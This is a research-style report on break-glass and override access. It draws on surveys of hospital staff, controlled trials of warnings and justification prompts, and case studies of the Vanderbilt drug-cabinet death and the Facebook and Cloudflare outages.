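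Logging can lead to staff not reading information they need. In Andresen and Aasland's survey, 5% had at least once avoided reading information they should have read because the system would record their access. Økland and colleagues (2011) surveyed 264 staff at Oslo University Hospital, and 15% agreed at least slightly that the thought of the log had stopped them from reading something they professionally should have read. In the same survey, 14% admitted reading confidential information without a professional reason. The log may therefore have deterred about as many people from proper reading as admitted to improper reading, though how often either happened is unknown. An override that warns staff more prominently than the ordinary log does could make this worse. A hospital that measures only the drop in record openings would count some of this missed reading as an improvement.

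### Substitutes that employees devise

Some employees who find official security measures unworkable devise substitutes that let them do their jobs while guarding against the risks they understand. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) called this "shadow security" in *Learning from “Shadow Security”*, an analysis of 118 in-depth interviews with employees of a large multinational organisation. Earlier researchers had treated compliance as a yes-or-no decision, but shadow security is a third response.

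Suppose an engineer has to show a design to a contractor who can't open the company's shared folder. She might email it in an encrypted file and tell him the password by phone. That would break the rule against sending designs outside the company, though she would have taken some care to keep this one secret. She may not realise that the contractor's email account will keep a copy for years, or that her employer would have no record of who can read it.

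The engineer would probably use an approved route if it were about as easy, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to introduce an override. *Comply or die is dead*, based on interviews with 126 employees about why they didn't follow security policies, likewise found that they saw security as conflicting with productive work. Threatening them with punishment doesn't remove that conflict. But an employee who believes her own method is safe has little reason to give it up for an official one, particularly if she has to justify herself each time she uses the official one.

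Neither set of interviews is specifically about overrides, or only about refused access, so both are only indirect evidence about the relief theory. Interviewees also tend to give respectable motives for breaking a rule. They may say "I had to get the job done" when the truth is "I couldn't be bothered", and the two motives would call for different remedies. A new route would help the engineer, but a colleague who couldn't be bothered with the old route might not bother with the new one either.

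Blocking workarounds without fixing the problem that causes them can make things worse. Hassidim and colleagues warn that if a hospital replaces passwords with smart cards, staff may leave their cards out for one another. If it requires fingerprints, they may go back to paper forms, which can get lost and won't appear in the electronic record for other clinicians to see.

### Asking before and after

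None of these studies measured circumvention before and after an organisation introduced an override. Ferreira's focus groups met before the Portuguese pilot, but their participants came from several institutions, and her figures for the pilot come from the access log. The Sørlandet trust changed its access rules in October 2012, but Hystad's data come from the following year.

A comparison would also need different questions. Hassidim and colleagues asked whether people had *ever* received a colleague's login, so the figure would stay near 74% among the same staff even if an override ended password sharing. Researchers would have to ask about the past month instead, and separate people who lacked permission from those who lacked an account, a free computer or time.

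The sample would have to be fairly large. Suppose 30% of staff borrowed a login in a typical month and the override reduced this to 20%. For an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the 5% significance level, researchers would need about 290 people before the change and another 290 afterwards. Each group would be nearly as large as the sample Hassidim and colleagues recruited in a year, and researchers would need even more people if borrowing varied widely between wards.

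Honest answers are harder to get than a large sample. Wester (2007), cited by Hystad, interviewed 41 staff at a Swedish university hospital, and 40 said that colleagues looked at confidential information improperly. When Andresen and Aasland asked people about their own behaviour, 18% admitted doing so. The numbers aren't directly comparable, since 40 people can all know about the same snooper, but people do seem to answer more freely about colleagues than about themselves. Similarly, most interviewees in *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* denied sharing logins, while five support staff acknowledged that it happened. Poor memory can also distort answers, as it probably did in the Australian survey of clinics and pharmacies.

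Introducing an override could also change how honestly staff answer questionnaires. Once a hospital has told staff to stop borrowing passwords and use the new button, admitting to borrowing one becomes more embarrassing, so the reported rate could fall while the practice continued. Researchers could partly guard against this by comparing logins with the staff rota. If someone logs in on a ward computer with the account of a nurse who is on holiday, the login is almost certainly borrowed. This check would miss a nurse who uses a colleague's open screen while both are on duty, so researchers would still have to spend time on the ward.

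## What controlled trials show about warnings, reasons and hard stops

No published trial seems to have compared wards with and without a break-glass prompt. However, trials have tested three things that a break-glass procedure relies on: contacting staff after an improper access, making a refusal awkward to override, and asking for a written reason. These trials measured what staff did rather than what they told a researcher, but only the trial of contacting staff was about access to records.

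### An email the same night

Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, studied 444 employees of a large academic medical centre. Between January and July 2018, the centre's monitoring system detected each of them opening the record of a patient they weren't treating and had no permission to look up. A random selection of 219 received an email that night stating that they had opened a record without a known work-related purpose and that unauthorised access violates privacy. The other 225 received no email.

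By the end of July, 4 of the 219 warned employees (2%) had improperly opened a record again, compared with 90 of the other 225 (40%). Those 90 people did so 326 times, an average of about 3.6 times each.

Jiang and colleagues call the trial nonrandomised, although they write that the people who got the email were chosen at random. Their paper's statistics section describes a comparison of hospitals' Medicaid costs, which must belong to another study. Culbertson worked for Protenus, which sells software for detecting improper access, so his employer stood to gain from a good result. These are reasons to be careful with the details, but they could hardly explain a gap between 2% and 40% unless the two groups were very different to begin with.

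Of the 326 repeat accesses, 313 were to the same patient's record as before, as were all four by warned employees. The email therefore mostly stopped people from going back to a record they had already seen. Unwarned employees accessed other patients' records 13 times and warned employees never did, which is much weaker evidence that a warning also keeps snoopers out of other patients' records.

The centre disciplined all the offenders, but only after the trial. The warned employees could not have known it would wait, so the email presumably raised their estimate of the chance of being caught and punished (p in the deterrence condition). But some of them may simply have learned that they were breaking a rule. The centre forbids staff to open the records of relatives or friends without prior written authorisation, and a nurse who checks her son's test results every few days may not think of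 herself as a snooper. Repeated visits to one patient's record would be consistent with this explanation. An email would work in both cases, but preventing the first visit would take better training for the nurse and more visible audits for the snooper.

The monitoring system could count only what employees did under their own logins. If a warned employee went back to the record on a colleague's unlocked screen, the trial would have recorded a success. The trial also didn't measure whether warned staff began avoiding records they needed, as some Norwegian staff said they had done because of the log.

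Jiang and colleagues report that every flagged access turned out to be a real breach. Few hospitals could count on flagging accesses that accurately, and a nurse who gets an accusing email after treating a patient properly may hesitate next time. The volume was also low, at about two newly flagged employees a day. At the Sørlandet trust in Norway, staff made about 550 overrides a day, and they would soon have started deleting an automatic email sent after each one. The trial supports promptly contacting people whose overrides look wrong, but not emailing everyone who breaks the glass.

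### A refusal that was hard to get past

Patients who take the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Brian Strom and his team at the University of Pennsylvania set the ordering software at two Philadelphia hospitals to block orders that would combine the two drugs. Clinicians could still get the order through by a deliberately inconvenient method, so Penn Medicine calls the block a "nearly hard stop". A full hard stop would have left them no way to place the order.

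According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, a doctor could get past the block either by stating in the order that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia or by phoning the pharmacist. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 junior doctors and nurse practitioners either to this block or to the hospitals' existing practice, in which a pharmacist phoned anyone who had ordered both drugs. The trial therefore did not compare the block with an ordinary pop-up.

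The trial began in August 2006. Clinicians who met the block did not reorder the drug within ten minutes in 111 of 194 cases (57%), compared with 20 of 148 cases (13.5%) in the other group. The ten-minute limit may have exaggerated the difference, since it left out doctors who changed their minds later, such as when a pharmacist called after half an hour. Clinicians with the block still reordered the drug within ten minutes in 43% of cases, even though the override was deliberately awkward to use.

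After six months, the university's ethics board ended the trial because four patients in the blocked group had waited too long for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, although Penn Medicine states that none of the four came to harm.

Four delays in 194 blocked orders is about 2%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 5%. That rate might be acceptable if nobody should ever prescribe the two drugs together, but about 300 patients a year at these hospitals receive both, some for good reason. The trial also counted every abandoned order as a desired response, whether or not the patient needed the drug. In an editorial on the trial, David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston argued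 that the patients who went without the antibiotic faced a greater risk than the combination would have posed.

Strom thought the delays probably happened because doctors got distracted partway through and never phoned the pharmacist. If so, the approved override did more damage than the refusal itself, because it made doctors stop what they were doing, find a phone and reach another person. A break-glass procedure that requires a nurse to ring a supervisor has the same weakness. It would be safer to let her complete the override on the screen that showed the refusal and have the supervisor ring her later.

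The ethics board had at first objected to the trial because it thought the block was so obviously beneficial that leaving half the clinicians without it would be unethical. It let the trial go ahead on condition that the researchers watched for harm and stopped early if they found any. A hospital that had simply switched on the block and counted the orders would have seen only the fourfold improvement.

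### Having to write a reason

Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds and similar infections, which antibiotics don't help. In an American trial that began in late 2011, all the clinicians received some education on the prescribing guidelines. The researchers tested three further measures, alone and in combination. One suggested other treatments on the ordering screen. Another sent clinicians emails comparing their prescribing with that of colleagues who had the lowest rates of inappropriate prescriptions. The third, "accountable justification", prompted them to type their reason for prescribing the antibiotic and added that reason to the patient's record.

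While the prompt was running, clinicians who had to write a justification cut inappropriate antibiotic prescriptions by more than the control group did. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that inappropriate prescribing rose in the year after the 18-month programme ended, and only the clinicians who had received peer comparisons were still doing better than the control group. Writing reasons seems to have restrained clinicians without changing their minds. This fading matters less for break-glass access, since a hospital can leave the prompt on indefinitely, but 18 months is too short to show whether people eventually stop thinking about what they type.

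Persell, Doctor and colleagues (2016) tried the same measures in *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, a randomised pilot with three or four clinicians in each group. Clinicians who had to give a reason prescribed antibiotics at 14 of 72 visits where the drugs were unsuitable in the year before the trial and 8 of 70 in the trial year, a fall of eight percentage points. Clinicians with no intervention went from 7 of 57 to 5 of 136, a fall of almost nine points. The groups were so small that the result for written reasons is compatible with anything from a fall of 20 points to a rise of four, so the pilot doesn't show that reasons are useless. But it shows that a hospital could easily credit a reason box with a fall in overrides that would have happened anyway.

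Emails comparing clinicians with their peers did much better in the pilot, where the rate fell from 42% to 12%. But the three clinicians who got them had started with by far the highest rate, so they had the most room to improve. The larger trial is better evidence for the same idea. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a 2026 review of randomised trials, also found more consistent results from accountability and feedback than from digital tools alone. A hospital could send each doctor their number of overrides next to those of colleagues in similar jobs. It would have to choose the colleagues carefully, as the antibiotic trial did. On a ward where everyone overrides constantly, a comparison with the average would reassure people that they were behaving normally.

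A doctor's reason for prescribing an antibiotic goes into the patient's record, where colleagues may see it the next day, but a nurse's reason for breaking the glass usually goes into an audit log, and at many hospitals nobody reads it. There is also a guideline on colds, so a doctor who can't justify an antibiotic has a good reason not to prescribe it, whereas a nurse who can't think what to write in the reason box may still need to see the record.

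Written reasons can also make it easier to go ahead with a flagged action. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, an observational study published in August 2026, examined a hospital's system for checking prescriptions before patients received them. The system intercepted only 3% of flagged prescriptions when doctors had documented a reason for keeping them, compared with 41% when they hadn't. Doctors with a sound case may be more likely to write it down, so these figures don't show that the reasons were excuses.

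The 2026 protocol for *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* describes a randomised trial that will test written justifications for risky opioid prescriptions. The prompt will appear only for patients at elevated risk and for certain orders, such as a first opioid in over a year or a high dose. It should therefore be rarer than most drug alerts and more like a break-glass prompt.

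### Nine alerts in ten

Doctors override most drug-interaction alerts, the pop-ups that warn them that two medicines may react badly. This is discouraging for anyone designing a prompt. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), a meta-analysis of 16 studies, found that doctors override 90% of these alerts, and that the rate stayed high even after hospitals had greatly reduced the number of alerts. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) put the rate at about 80% in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Rates varied widely between studies, from 55% to 96% in the preprint.

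Many of these overrides are medically justified. NEJM Journal Watch describes a Dutch study in which intensive-care doctors and pharmacists judged only 62% of potential interaction alerts to be clinically relevant. Sometimes a critically ill patient needs the drug combination despite the risk. O'Sullivan and colleagues found studies in which 3% of overrides were inappropriate and others in which more than 90% were, so the override rate alone is a very poor guide to how often doctors are wrong to override.

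An alert can also be worth having even if doctors dismiss most of its warnings, as long as they heed the important ones. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies of various prescribing alerts, almost all of which reported some improvement in prescribing. Effects on patients are less certain. Only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review looked at clinical outcomes.

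The reasons doctors pick from a menu explain little about why they override alerts. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts in 2020. The most common reasons were "Will Monitor as Recommended" and "Will Adjust the Dose as Recommended", so many of the logged overrides came from doctors who said they would follow the advice. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of a high blood pressure alert, the most common reasons were promises to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. A reviewer can check whether a doctor kept a promise like these, which is harder to do with a reason like "patient care".

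According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, frequent false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss the alerts that matter. Researchers call this alert fatigue, and it resembles normalisation. They lack well-defined criteria for deciding when it is present, so Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) searched earlier reviews for definitions and measures of it.

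Clinicians seem to pay more attention to rarer alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain common painkillers. The number of alerts rose from 232 in 2020 to 612 in 2024, but the share that clinicians overrode stayed between 34% and 40%. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had taken such painkillers before, but only about 4% when the patient hadn't, so they were evidently reading the alert or at least thinking about the patient rather than clicking through by habit. Some of these overrides may still have been mistakes, since having taken a drug before doesn't make it safe.

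### Why a drug alert is a poor stand-in for a refusal

At the Portuguese hospital, doctors who weren't on the list for genetic reports overrode about 55% of the warnings they met, or somewhat more if repeated tries count as one. This is a fairer comparison with the 90% override rate for alerts than the 0.1% for Australia's emergency function, because the 90% is a share of the alerts that doctors saw and the 0.1% is a share of all accesses to records. The 90% rate shouldn't be used to predict how often staff will click through break-glass prompts.

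Breaking the glass is also a different kind of choice from dismissing a drug alert. A doctor who dismisses an alert is making a clinical judgement within her job, with more information about the patient than the software has. She can expect no questions unless something goes wrong. When she breaks the glass, she does something she isn't normally allowed to do, under her own name, and a privacy officer may ask her to explain it. If she believes she may be asked, she has a much stronger reason to stop and think.

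Frequency may matter more than either of these. Intensive-care doctors see interaction alerts every day, mostly about risks they already know and have decided to accept. A doctor who sees a break-glass prompt twice a year has had little chance to form a habit. But secretaries at Sørlandet averaged about ten overrides a month each, so for them the prompt was probably much more like a drug alert. The alert studies are therefore a useful warning about what happens when refusals interrupt ordinary work, but they are little help in predicting how a nurse will treat a refusal she has never seen before.

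### A trial of the prompt itself

Most aspects of break-glass access remain untested. The three trials covered the effect of a warning on people who had already misused access, the drawbacks of an awkward override, and the effect of a reason that colleagues can read. None counted borrowed logins, so they can't show whether an override makes staff less likely to bypass restrictions in unsanctioned ways. None followed the same staff long enough to show whether overrides become routine over several years. The trials also didn't test whether reviewers can tell a justified override from an improper one, and they didn't cover emergency accounts for operations teams.

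A hospital could run a randomized trial with software it already has. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, a 2024 pilot on anticoagulant drugs, built random assignment into the record system, which allocated each prescriber to a group when an alert was due. The pilot enrolled 134 prescribers, and about a third of the alerts led them to change the order. The same method would work for access prompts, but it would be better to assign whole wards, because otherwise a nurse who got the prompt could ask a colleague who didn't to open the record.

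A trial could give some wards only a silent log, others a prompt, and others a prompt followed within a day by a message about any override that looked doubtful. Reviewers who didn't know which ward a case came from could judge a random sample of accesses, and researchers could compare logins with the staff rota to find borrowed accounts. The researchers would also need to check for delayed treatment and agree beforehand how much of it would end the trial.

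In the anticoagulant pilot, the system didn't keep the original order when a prescriber corrected it because of the alert, so the researchers had to change how the system captured the data. A break-glass trial would have a similar problem if its access log recorded only completed overrides, because the log would omit everyone who saw the warning and didn't open the chart. The trial would need to record those people and check whether someone opened the same patient's chart a few minutes later under another user's name.

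## What case reports show: a fatal drug error and engineers locked out

Evidence on fatal overrides and failed emergency routes comes from investigations after the event, because researchers can't run trials of either. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville in 2017, a nurse used a drug cabinet's override when there was no emergency and took out the wrong drug, and the patient died. During Facebook's worldwide outage in 2021, engineers couldn't reach the machines they needed to repair. After two outages in late 2025, Cloudflare concluded that too few of its engineers could use its emergency routes.

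### How a drug cabinet's override works

Many hospital wards keep drugs in automated dispensing cabinets, which unlock a drawer when a nurse selects a drug on the screen. Normally a doctor enters an order, a pharmacist checks it, and the drug then appears under the patient's name. An override lets a nurse take out a drug before a pharmacist has reviewed the order. Hospitals provide it for urgent cases, such as a patient who has stopped breathing.

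An override removes the pharmacist's check for a wrong dose or a dangerous combination. It also removes the short list of drugs under the patient's name, which would have been the more useful of the two protections at Vanderbilt. If the doctor has ordered three drugs, the nurse normally chooses among those three, but on override she can choose any drug the hospital has made available that way.

The main record of the case is the *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018) from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs America's largest public health insurance programmes. The document prints the inspectors' findings beside the hospital's reply. Vanderbilt's policy required a pharmacist to review orders for high-risk drugs before a nurse removed them, unless the delay would harm the patient.

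The inspectors also cited a 2018 comment from a vice president of the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety organisation. She said the institute had long considered cabinet overrides potentially problematic, partly because staff sometimes use them without an order. This can happen when nobody has written down a doctor's spoken instruction, or when a nurse expects an order that hasn't arrived. A nurse who guesses correctly saves a few minutes, but nobody else has had a chance to catch a wrong guess.

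### Ten minutes after the pharmacist's approval

Charlene Murphey, 75, entered the hospital on 24 December 2017 with a brain bleed. Two days later she was alert, improving and waiting for a bed on an ordinary ward. She was claustrophobic and asked for something to calm her before a scan, so her doctor ordered Versed, a brand of the sedative midazolam. The radiology nurses declined to give it because they thought she would need monitoring afterwards. Her ward therefore sent RaDonda Vaught, who was helping wherever needed that day and also training a new colleague.

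| Time on 26 December | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:47 pm | The order for Versed enters the system |
| 2:49 pm | A pharmacist approves it, and the cabinet makes Versed available under Murphey's name |
| 2:59 pm | Vaught takes out vecuronium by override |
| Not recorded | Vaught injects the drug in radiology and leaves |
| 3:29 pm | Staff call the emergency team |

Vaught told the inspectors that she had looked for Versed under Murphey's name and couldn't find it. She switched to override, typed "VE" and chose the first drug on the list while talking to her trainee. The cabinet searched by generic name unless the user chose otherwise, so it offered vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. The same setting may explain why her first search failed, though that is a guess.

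Vaught went past several warnings. A red box on the screen stated that overrides were for orders needed immediately, and another message warned that the drug wasn't on the patient's profile. Versed comes as a liquid, but vecuronium is a powder that must be mixed with liquid. According to PSQH's *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider*, she noticed the powder and turned the vial over to read the mixing instructions, but never read the drug's name on the front. The vial's red cap was labeled "WARNING: PARALYZING AGENT".

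PSQH also notes that the hospital had no specific precautions for removing this drug by override. The two on-screen messages would have looked much the same for a mild painkiller. The first warning about paralysis was on the vial, so it came only after the drawer had opened.

Later safeguards were missing too. Radiology didn't yet have the barcode scanners that staff elsewhere in the hospital used when giving drugs. Technicians could see Murphey on a camera, but the picture wasn't sharp enough to show whether she was breathing. A porter found her unresponsive, and one technician guessed that she had been alone for about 30 minutes by then. Staff restarted her heart. Another nurse discovered the mistake by reading the vial. Vaught told the doctors at once and filed a report in the hospital's system that afternoon. Murphey had severe brain damage and died early the next morning.

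The pharmacist's check and the log both worked. The pharmacist approved the drug Murphey was supposed to have, but the override let Vaught take a different one that nobody had ordered. The log recorded that drug and the time to the minute, but a reviewer who read it the next morning would have been too late, because an injected drug is even harder to take back than a disclosed record.

An immediate alert might have helped. Vaught estimated that the walk to radiology took five minutes or less. A pharmacist alerted at 2:59 that a nurse had overridden the cabinet for a paralysing drug would have had about that long to phone the ward and have someone stop her. Such alerts would work only if they were rare enough for the pharmacist to take each one seriously.

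### The prosecution and the defence

On 25 March 2022, a jury found Vaught guilty of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, according to KFF Health News' *Nurse Convicted of Neglect and Negligent Homicide for Fatal Drug Error*. It acquitted her of the more serious charge of reckless homicide. She did not go to prison.

Prosecutors argued that Vaught circumvented safeguards by putting the cabinet into override mode (KFF Health News' *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error*). The state's expert witness argued that she violated the standard of care nurses owe their patients (CBS News). Her lawyer replied that she hadn't acted outside the norm and that problems at Vanderbilt were at least partly to blame (Court TV's *former nurse guilty of homicide in medication error death*). Nurses and nursing experts told KFF Health News that staff at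 many hospitals routinely use overrides to get drugs quickly.

Vaught used an approved route for a purpose that the hospital's policy didn't cover. "Circumvented" is a strange word for this, because Vanderbilt had provided the override button and chosen to make vecuronium available through it. But its policy allowed staff to skip the pharmacist only if a delay would harm the patient. Murphey's scan could wait, and radiology was ready to send her back to the ward if nobody came. Most of the overrides in the hospital logs from Norway and Portugal may have been similar.

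The cabinet's log for the previous few months could show whether other nurses at Vanderbilt normally did this, if someone counted the overrides and worked out how many were urgent. If most weren't urgent, nurses would have learned to ignore the red box, as the theory of normalisation predicts. That would weaken the prosecution's point about the warnings on the screen.

The defence's claim about routine overrides helps explain why Vaught overrode the cabinet, but it does much less to explain the failure to check the vial's label. A nurse can override the cabinet every day and still read every label, and most presumably do. That leaves distraction or carelessness to explain the second mistake. The hospital's own regulatory officer told the inspectors that Vaught had gone through "numerous" safety points. He meant this as a defence of the hospital, but it is a weak one if a distracted nurse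 can pass that many warnings in a few minutes.

It's also hard to see what the punishment could deter. Vaught believed she was holding Versed, so she couldn't weigh the risk of being caught the way a clerk who knowingly snoops on his neighbour can. Her conviction may make other nurses slower to use an override and slower to admit mistakes. AORN (2022), the American association of operating-room nurses, describes a "chilling effect" on the profession and asks how many nurses will now report their own errors.

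That is a concern rather than a measured finding. It matters for overrides because a cabinet's log shows which drug a nurse took but not which one she meant to take. If she takes the wrong drug, notices in time and puts it back, a reviewer will probably learn why only if she tells someone.

### What Vanderbilt changed

The hospital began by removing vecuronium from the override list on 1 March 2018, about two months after Murphey's death. It left rocuronium, another paralysing drug, on the list because staff may need it at once when a patient can't breathe. When the inspectors visited that November, a pharmacist typed "RO" into a cabinet and a drawer opened with three vials of rocuronium inside.

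The hospital's reasoning was partly sound, since a patient can die while a nurse waits for a pharmacist. One manager also pointed out that rocuronium is a generic name, so a nurse who wanted it would find it. But a nurse looking for another drug could select it by mistake. A nurse who typed "RO" to find Rocephin, a brand of the common antibiotic ceftriaxone, could have been offered rocuronium, just as Vaught was offered vecuronium.

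The inspection led CMS to threaten to end the hospital's Medicare agreement on 9 December 2018 unless it corrected the problems, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS threatens to terminate Vanderbilt’s Medicare contract after fatal medication error*. CMS accepted the hospital's plan on 29 November, as Nashville Medical News' *Vanderbilt Comments on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan* (2018) reports. The plan made these changes for paralysing drugs:

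- A nurse using the override has to type "PARA", which brings up only the hospital's four paralysing drugs. Typing the drug's own name no longer works.
- The screen warns that the drug stops breathing and that the patient must be on a ventilator.
- The vials come in shrink wrap.
- Two registered nurses check the drug before anyone gives it.
- Managers review monthly reports of overrides for at least three months, and periodically after that.

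The "PARA" search is the best of these. Nobody looking for a sedative will type it by accident, and a nurse who needs a paralysing drug can type four letters about as fast as two. She has to remember the code under pressure, so the hospital put signs on the cabinets. The new warning is more specific than the red box, but a nurse could still go past it, as Vaught did with several earlier warnings.

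The check by a second nurse could have caught the mistake even after Vaught left the cabinet. It takes longer, but a patient who needs a breathing tube usually has several staff at the bedside. The hospital should time the check in practice, because the Philadelphia trial of blocked drug orders showed that a safeguard that seemed obviously beneficial could delay treatment.

The monthly reports would not have helped Murphey, but they could show whether nurses are taking out paralysing drugs for patients who aren't having trouble breathing, before another patient dies. Tanios and Degnan, who assessed the hospital's corrective actions, argue that a process for handling these drugs has to identify near misses as well as prevent errors. A log of overrides will include some near misses, but reviewers would have to ask nurses about the vials they returned unopened.

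### Facebook's emergency route fails too

Facebook went offline on 4 October 2021 at about 11:39 am Eastern Time and came back that evening, according to Communications of the ACM. WhatsApp and Instagram went down with it. Facebook (2021) reported in its first statement that the cause of the outage had also affected many of the internal tools its engineers use every day, which made the problem harder to find and fix.

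Facebook explained the next day that the trouble began in the system that manages the capacity of its backbone, the fibre-optic network that links its data centres. During routine maintenance, someone ran a command to check the available capacity, and it disconnected the whole backbone. BTW Media notes that a tool for auditing commands was defective. Facebook's DNS servers, which direct other computers to its sites, then automatically stopped announcing their own location, so nobody on the internet could reach them even though they were still running.

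The failure blocked several ways of repairing it at once. Engineers normally worked on the data centres over the network that had just gone down, and many of their tools for investigating outages depended on DNS. Facebook's "out-of-band" network, a separate connection for managing equipment when the main one fails, was also down, according to Facebook's explanation as quoted in a message to the network operators' mailing list NANOG (2021).

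The remaining option was to send people to the buildings. Santosh Janardhan, the executive in charge of Facebook's infrastructure, wrote that it took "extra time" to activate the secure access procedures that let them enter and work on the servers (Data Center Frontier's *Facebook*). Engadget quotes him explaining that the sites are hard to enter and the routers are hard to modify even on site. Once the backbone was working, engineers restored services gradually because a surge in demand for power and computing might have caused more crashes. The wait for access therefore accounted for only part of the roughly six-hour outage.

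The locks on Facebook's doors and routers worked as intended by stopping people from walking in and changing things. Removing them wouldn't make sense, because they protect the company every day and caused serious problems on one afternoon. The failure of the out-of-band network is more worrying, because that network existed to work when the main one didn't.

Emergency access requires a working connection to the equipment as well as a valid password. An emergency account kept in a safe would not have let the engineers in, because they would still have had no connection to the machines.

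Janardhan wrote that there was "plenty for us to learn from this one". Previous drills had helped with the recovery, according to BTW Media, but they hadn't ensured that engineers could get in when the main network and its backup failed together.

### Cloudflare widens its emergency access

Cloudflare runs a network that delivers and protects other companies' websites. On 18 November 2025, the network had serious trouble delivering traffic for about two hours and ten minutes. On 5 December, it failed again for 28% of the applications that rely on it, for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare (2026) traces both outages to changes in configuration, the settings that control how its software behaves.

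Cloudflare tested new software on its own employees first, then on growing shares of customers, and could reverse a release automatically if something looked wrong. But it sent configuration changes to the whole network within seconds. The November change was a routine, automatic update to a system for detecting bots. In December, engineers were hurrying to protect customers from a newly found weakness in React, a popular framework for building websites.

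The fast route for configuration changes wasn't an override, because no restriction blocked the changes. But it shared a fault with the Vanderbilt cabinet. Every configuration change took the fast route, so the company couldn't treat its use as exceptional. Skipping the checks made some sense for the urgent December change, but much less for a routine update.

Cloudflare had the opposite problem, because its break-glass procedure was too restrictive. The procedure let certain people raise their own privileges for urgent work during a serious incident. But Cloudflare protects its internal systems with its own products, so an outage across its network could lock engineers out of the tools they needed to end it. In its May 2026 report, Cloudflare acknowledged that its emergency routes had been "restricted to a handful of people" and had given access to only a limited set of tools.

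The company checked which tools its engineers needed to see what was happening, find faults and make changes. It then built backup ways to authorise access to 18 important services. On 7 April 2026, after exercises with small teams, it held a drill with more than 200 staff.

This is a sensible response, but outsiders can't yet tell how well it works. Cloudflare reports how many people took part in the drill, but not how many got in or how long it took. A drill on a healthy network can also miss a hidden dependency like Facebook's, unless the organisers switch off the ordinary tools first. The lengths of the two outages don't show how much time engineers lost waiting for access, so nobody can tell from them how much sooner the new routes would have ended either outage.

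Wider access also brings back the risk that the old restriction guarded against. If 200 people can use an emergency route instead of five, someone will probably be awake to use it, but more people could also misuse it or lose control of their credentials. The May report describes backup routes and practice sessions but doesn't explain how anyone reviews use of the routes afterwards. Cloudflare may well have a review process. It will need that process more than it did when only a handful of people had access and it could have asked each of them in person.

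The most useful changes may be those that make emergencies rarer. Most configuration changes now spread gradually, and the system reverses them if it detects a problem. If the bot-detection system receives data it can't read, it keeps using the previous version, or lets traffic through if there isn't one. Cloudflare claims that this work would have prevented both outages. If so, staff would not have needed break-glass access on either day.

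### Too easy and too hard

Vanderbilt's override was too easy to use when it shouldn't have been used, while engineers at Facebook and Cloudflare found their emergency routes too hard to use when they needed them. Advice based on only one kind of case would make the other kind worse. If a hospital copied Facebook's precautions, patients who couldn't breathe would have to wait while someone fetched a key. A technology company that copied Vanderbilt's cabinet would let a distracted engineer shut down its network with two keystrokes.

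Paralysing drugs are a difficult case because a delay of a few minutes can kill a patient who can't breathe, and a mistaken override can kill a patient who was breathing on their own. Adding a general delay would reduce the risk of mistakes but endanger patients who need the drug quickly. The "PARA" search avoids this problem because it obstructs a nurse who wants a sedative but hardly slows one who wants a paralysing drug.

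Emergency routes for engineers need a different test. A team can list everything a route depends on, such as the network, login service, DNS, door locks and the phone system that carries the alerts. If anything on the list could fail along with the system the route is meant to restore, the team needs another way in.

Drills let engineers practise using an emergency route without making real overrides common. Nurses could practise the same way on a training cabinet, which would let a hospital restrict the real override without slowing nurses down in a crisis.

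### Why uneventful overrides leave no report

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure is possible. The Vanderbilt records show how a search by generic name, an override and an unread label combined to kill a patient. Facebook's account shows that one command can disable both a network and the means of repairing it. Neither shows how often such failures happen, because nobody wrote reports on the overrides that went well.

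Suppose the nurses at a hospital make 50 cabinet overrides a day, and one override in ten years leads to a death. That is one death in about 180,000 overrides. At a second hospital, where nurses make five overrides a day, one death in ten years is one in about 18,000. The case report would be identical at both hospitals, even though the death rate per override is ten times as high at the second.

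At another American hospital, federal inspectors found no adequate system to stop staff from using overrides to withdraw large doses of drugs such as opioids and sedatives. The problem affected all 27 patients whose records they reviewed. This doesn't mean that it affected every patient at the hospital, since inspectors presumably chose those records because something already looked wrong.

Even a fatal override can go unreported. Vanderbilt did not report Murphey's death to the state health department. The medical examiner's office heard about a possible medication error but not which drug was involved, and declined to take the case. The death certificate attributed her death to the bleed in her brain. The federal inspection came ten months later, in response to a complaint. Without that complaint, there might have been no public record of the override.

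Successful overrides are even less visible. If a nurse uses one to get a drug to a dying patient in time, the patient's record will describe the treatment but probably not the override. If an engineer uses one to prevent an outage, customers never notice and the company has little reason to publish anything. Case reports therefore make overrides look more dangerous than they are and rarely show the harm that overrides prevent.

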